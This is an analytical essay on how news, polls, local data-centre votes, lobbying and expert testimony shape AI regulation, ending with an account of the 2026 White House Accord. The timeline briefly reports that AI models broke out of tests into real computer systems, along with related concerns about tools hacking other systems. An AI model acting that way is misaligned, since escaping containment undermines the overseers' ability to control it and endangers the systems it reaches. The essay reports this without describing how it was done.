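Psychologists have studied this with topics other than AI. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons had people read about a plan to lower speed limits. People became more hostile to the plan when there was still a small chance that it wouldn't take effect, but more favourable when it was certain to, apparently because they were making the best of a restriction they couldn't escape.

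If AI works the same way, simply calling it inevitable would help vendors, but saying that it is inevitable and its course is still undecided might hurt them. Readers who believed the second claim would accept that AI is coming and fight over its course. That would fit a country where people use AI more than ever and want the government to restrain it. The analogy is limited, however, because a speed limit changes on a known date by a known amount, whereas AI arrives gradually and people disagree about what has arrived.

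Researchers could test this directly with the two versions of the story about the X-ray program, one ruling out delay and the other mentioning that the health minister could order a trial. They should ask readers whether they want a trial and, separately, whether they think the minister could bring one about. Suppose that 70 per cent of each group want a trial, but that 60 per cent of those who read the second version think it possible, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the first. An ordinary opinion poll, which asks only what people want, would find no effect. The effect would appear later, when fewer readers of the first version wrote to the minister. All the polls in this section are therefore consistent with the critics' argument that claims of inevitability discourage political action.

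### What voters did when they had a choice

On 3 November 2026, voters in several states decided local measures on data centres, though not on AI itself. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favouring limits won 40 of the 41 measures it counted. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

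| Type of measure | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning and other steps towards construction | 6 | Defeated |
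| Review requirement in Harwood | 1 | Defeated |

These results are hard to reconcile with a public that has resigned itself to AI. But 40 out of 41 exaggerates how widespread the opposition is. On Bonatesta's list, 21 of the measures were in Ohio, including four on separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington. Nine of the 40 victories were non-binding. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where residents are already angry enough to collect signatures, so the results don't show how a randomly chosen town would vote.

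The votes also don't show what voters think of AI. Opponents of data centres mostly talk about electricity demand, bills and other local effects, and somebody who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a data centre next door. Nuclear plants met the same local reluctance in 1978. The votes do show that people will use a veto when they have one. A company can build elsewhere, but if enough places refuse, it will have to pay more, wait longer or offer better terms.

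### News as evidence for regulators

News can also influence regulation without changing anyone's vote, because officials use it to find out what is going wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, takes many of its entries from newspaper articles, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. Journalists helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an algorithm. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

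*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) proposes that regulators use news more systematically and examines how the risks reported would vary by country. The researchers collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. The language model GPT-4o found 36,793 negative effects in 12,385 of the articles (about 40 per cent) and sorted the effects into seven types of risk. The table shows four of these types, as percentages of the articles that reported any harm.

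| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 38% | 21% | 18% |
| India | 29% | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| Australia | 35% | 39% | 21% | 22% |
| Israel | 25% | 35% | 26% | 15% |
| South Africa | 45% | 33% | 24% | 19% |

A regulator who ranked AI's dangers by news coverage would start with economic and environmental harm in South Africa and malicious use in Australia. Those priorities may be right if the two countries have different problems, but they may also reflect what editors in each country consider news.

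The least covered risk, which appeared in 9 per cent of the articles, was that people rely too much on AI or lose control of their own decisions. When a doctor gradually stops checking an X-ray program's results, there is no launch, lawsuit or accident on a particular day for a reporter to write about. An agency that learns about AI from newspapers would therefore hear about this problem later than the others.

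In the American results, articles about discrimination and toxic content were most common in right-wing outlets, at 36 per cent of those reporting harm, followed by left-wing outlets at 25 per cent. These percentages alone could mislead an official into thinking that both sides wanted the same protection. They complained about different things, and a rule that satisfied one side might make the other angrier. Right-wing outlets objected to image generators that drew America's founders as people of colour and chatbots that were unfair to conservatives. Left-wing outlets objected to mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and to police arresting a pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match.

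Allaham and colleagues describe journalists as structurally independent of companies, which makes news a useful check on what companies report about themselves. This is true of investigations such as the Dutch one, but less so of routine coverage that relies on vendors' material. They removed sites that distribute press releases, but couldn't remove press releases that reporters had rewritten. Paywalls and missing pages left them with only 17.5 per cent of the articles they tried to collect, so they probably have little from the expensive newspapers that officials read.

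### Company experts as witnesses and advisers

Legislators can also ask the companies directly. At a much-reported US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, two of the three witnesses, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM, worked for vendors. The third was Gary Marcus. By the usual way of counting, industry had 67 per cent of the witnesses, the same share Barakat found among people quoted in *The New York Times*.

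But the industry witnesses at the hearing disagreed about who should regulate AI. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models, and Marcus also wanted a new agency. Montgomery thought existing regulators should handle AI according to how people use it. Licensing might also have burdened OpenAI's rivals, but it was under consideration because a vendor had proposed it. The number of witnesses is therefore a poor measure of how many options legislators hear about.

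The imbalance can be larger in private. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Outsiders have a far larger share in every newspaper count, so anyone who thinks newspapers quote too many executives has much more reason to worry about these meetings.

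Access of this kind doesn't guarantee control. The European Union adopted its AI Act the next year, with obligations for developers of general-purpose models that several companies and governments had tried to weaken. The meetings may have softened the law, or officials may have needed them to write rules that engineers could follow. Comparing successive drafts of the law with what each company had asked for would help distinguish between these possibilities, which the number of meetings can't do.

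Lobbying has grown along with the coverage. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that more than 450 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Many of them buy AI rather than sell it. ChatGPT's success could explain the growth in both lobbying and coverage, so the parallel growth doesn't show that one caused the other.

### The White House Accord, step by step

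On 29 September 2026, after weeks of intense coverage, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, a one-page set of voluntary commitments, was the most important American decision about AI safety this autumn.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems |
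| 8–9 September | Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led the news, and Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development |
| 17–20 September | In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm |
| 29 September | Executives had lunch at the White House, and Trump and the companies signed the accord |
| 30 September | Quinnipiac reported 86% support for requiring independent safety standards |
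| 3 November | Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures |
| 3 December | The White House said the companies would form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month |

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They also agreed to work to stop their tools from hacking into other systems, a problem that had been in the news. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

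A Reuters report in The Straits Times named Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among those at the private lunch. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds Elon Musk. Neither report names anyone from a trade union, a consumer group or a university. Such people may have attended, but the reporters evidently didn't consider them central to the story. Afterwards, Trump answered questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him.

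Only some ways of dealing with AI's dangers came up that day. The table compares the accord and the accounts by Basu and The Straits Times with what people had been discussing elsewhere.

| Option | What happened to it on 29 September |
|---|---|
| Voluntary controls and audits | The companies agreed to them |
| A board to police safety | Trump said he was considering one with ten members |
| Binding rules | The accord referred vaguely to future "laws or regulations" |
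| A slowdown | Amodei was its best-known advocate in the industry, but the accord didn't include it |
| A pause | It doesn't appear in either account, though Sanders had proposed one three weeks earlier |
| Fewer data centres | Trump repeated his support for building more |
| Licensing, liability or public ownership | None of them appears in either account |

The outcome was close to what an industry worried about regulation might want, but well short of what the public wanted, since 86 per cent supported *requiring* companies to meet independent standards. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

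The companies got a voluntary agreement even though reporters did much of what critics ask of them, so flattering coverage is not to blame. Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Reuters reported that 55 per cent of people thought slowing AI would be good, and that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, the kind of interest that news stories often omit. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings.

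The order of events can't show that the coverage produced the accord. The escapes from testing could have led to both, because they alarmed reporters and officials at the same time. The guest list and the donation also don't show that the companies wrote the terms. Trump already opposed slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage, so he might have chosen a voluntary agreement without any encouragement.

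It is also unclear what would have happened without the alarming stories. The companies might have promised nothing, in which case the coverage achieved something. Or Congress might have passed a law more quietly, in which case a well-publicised lunch helped to prevent it. The invitations and early drafts would help to decide between these possibilities. If the White House was already planning the accord before 8 September, Coxon's resignation can't have started it. If the early drafts included mandatory audits that were removed after the companies commented, that would be good evidence that the industry had influence through the drafting rather than the news.
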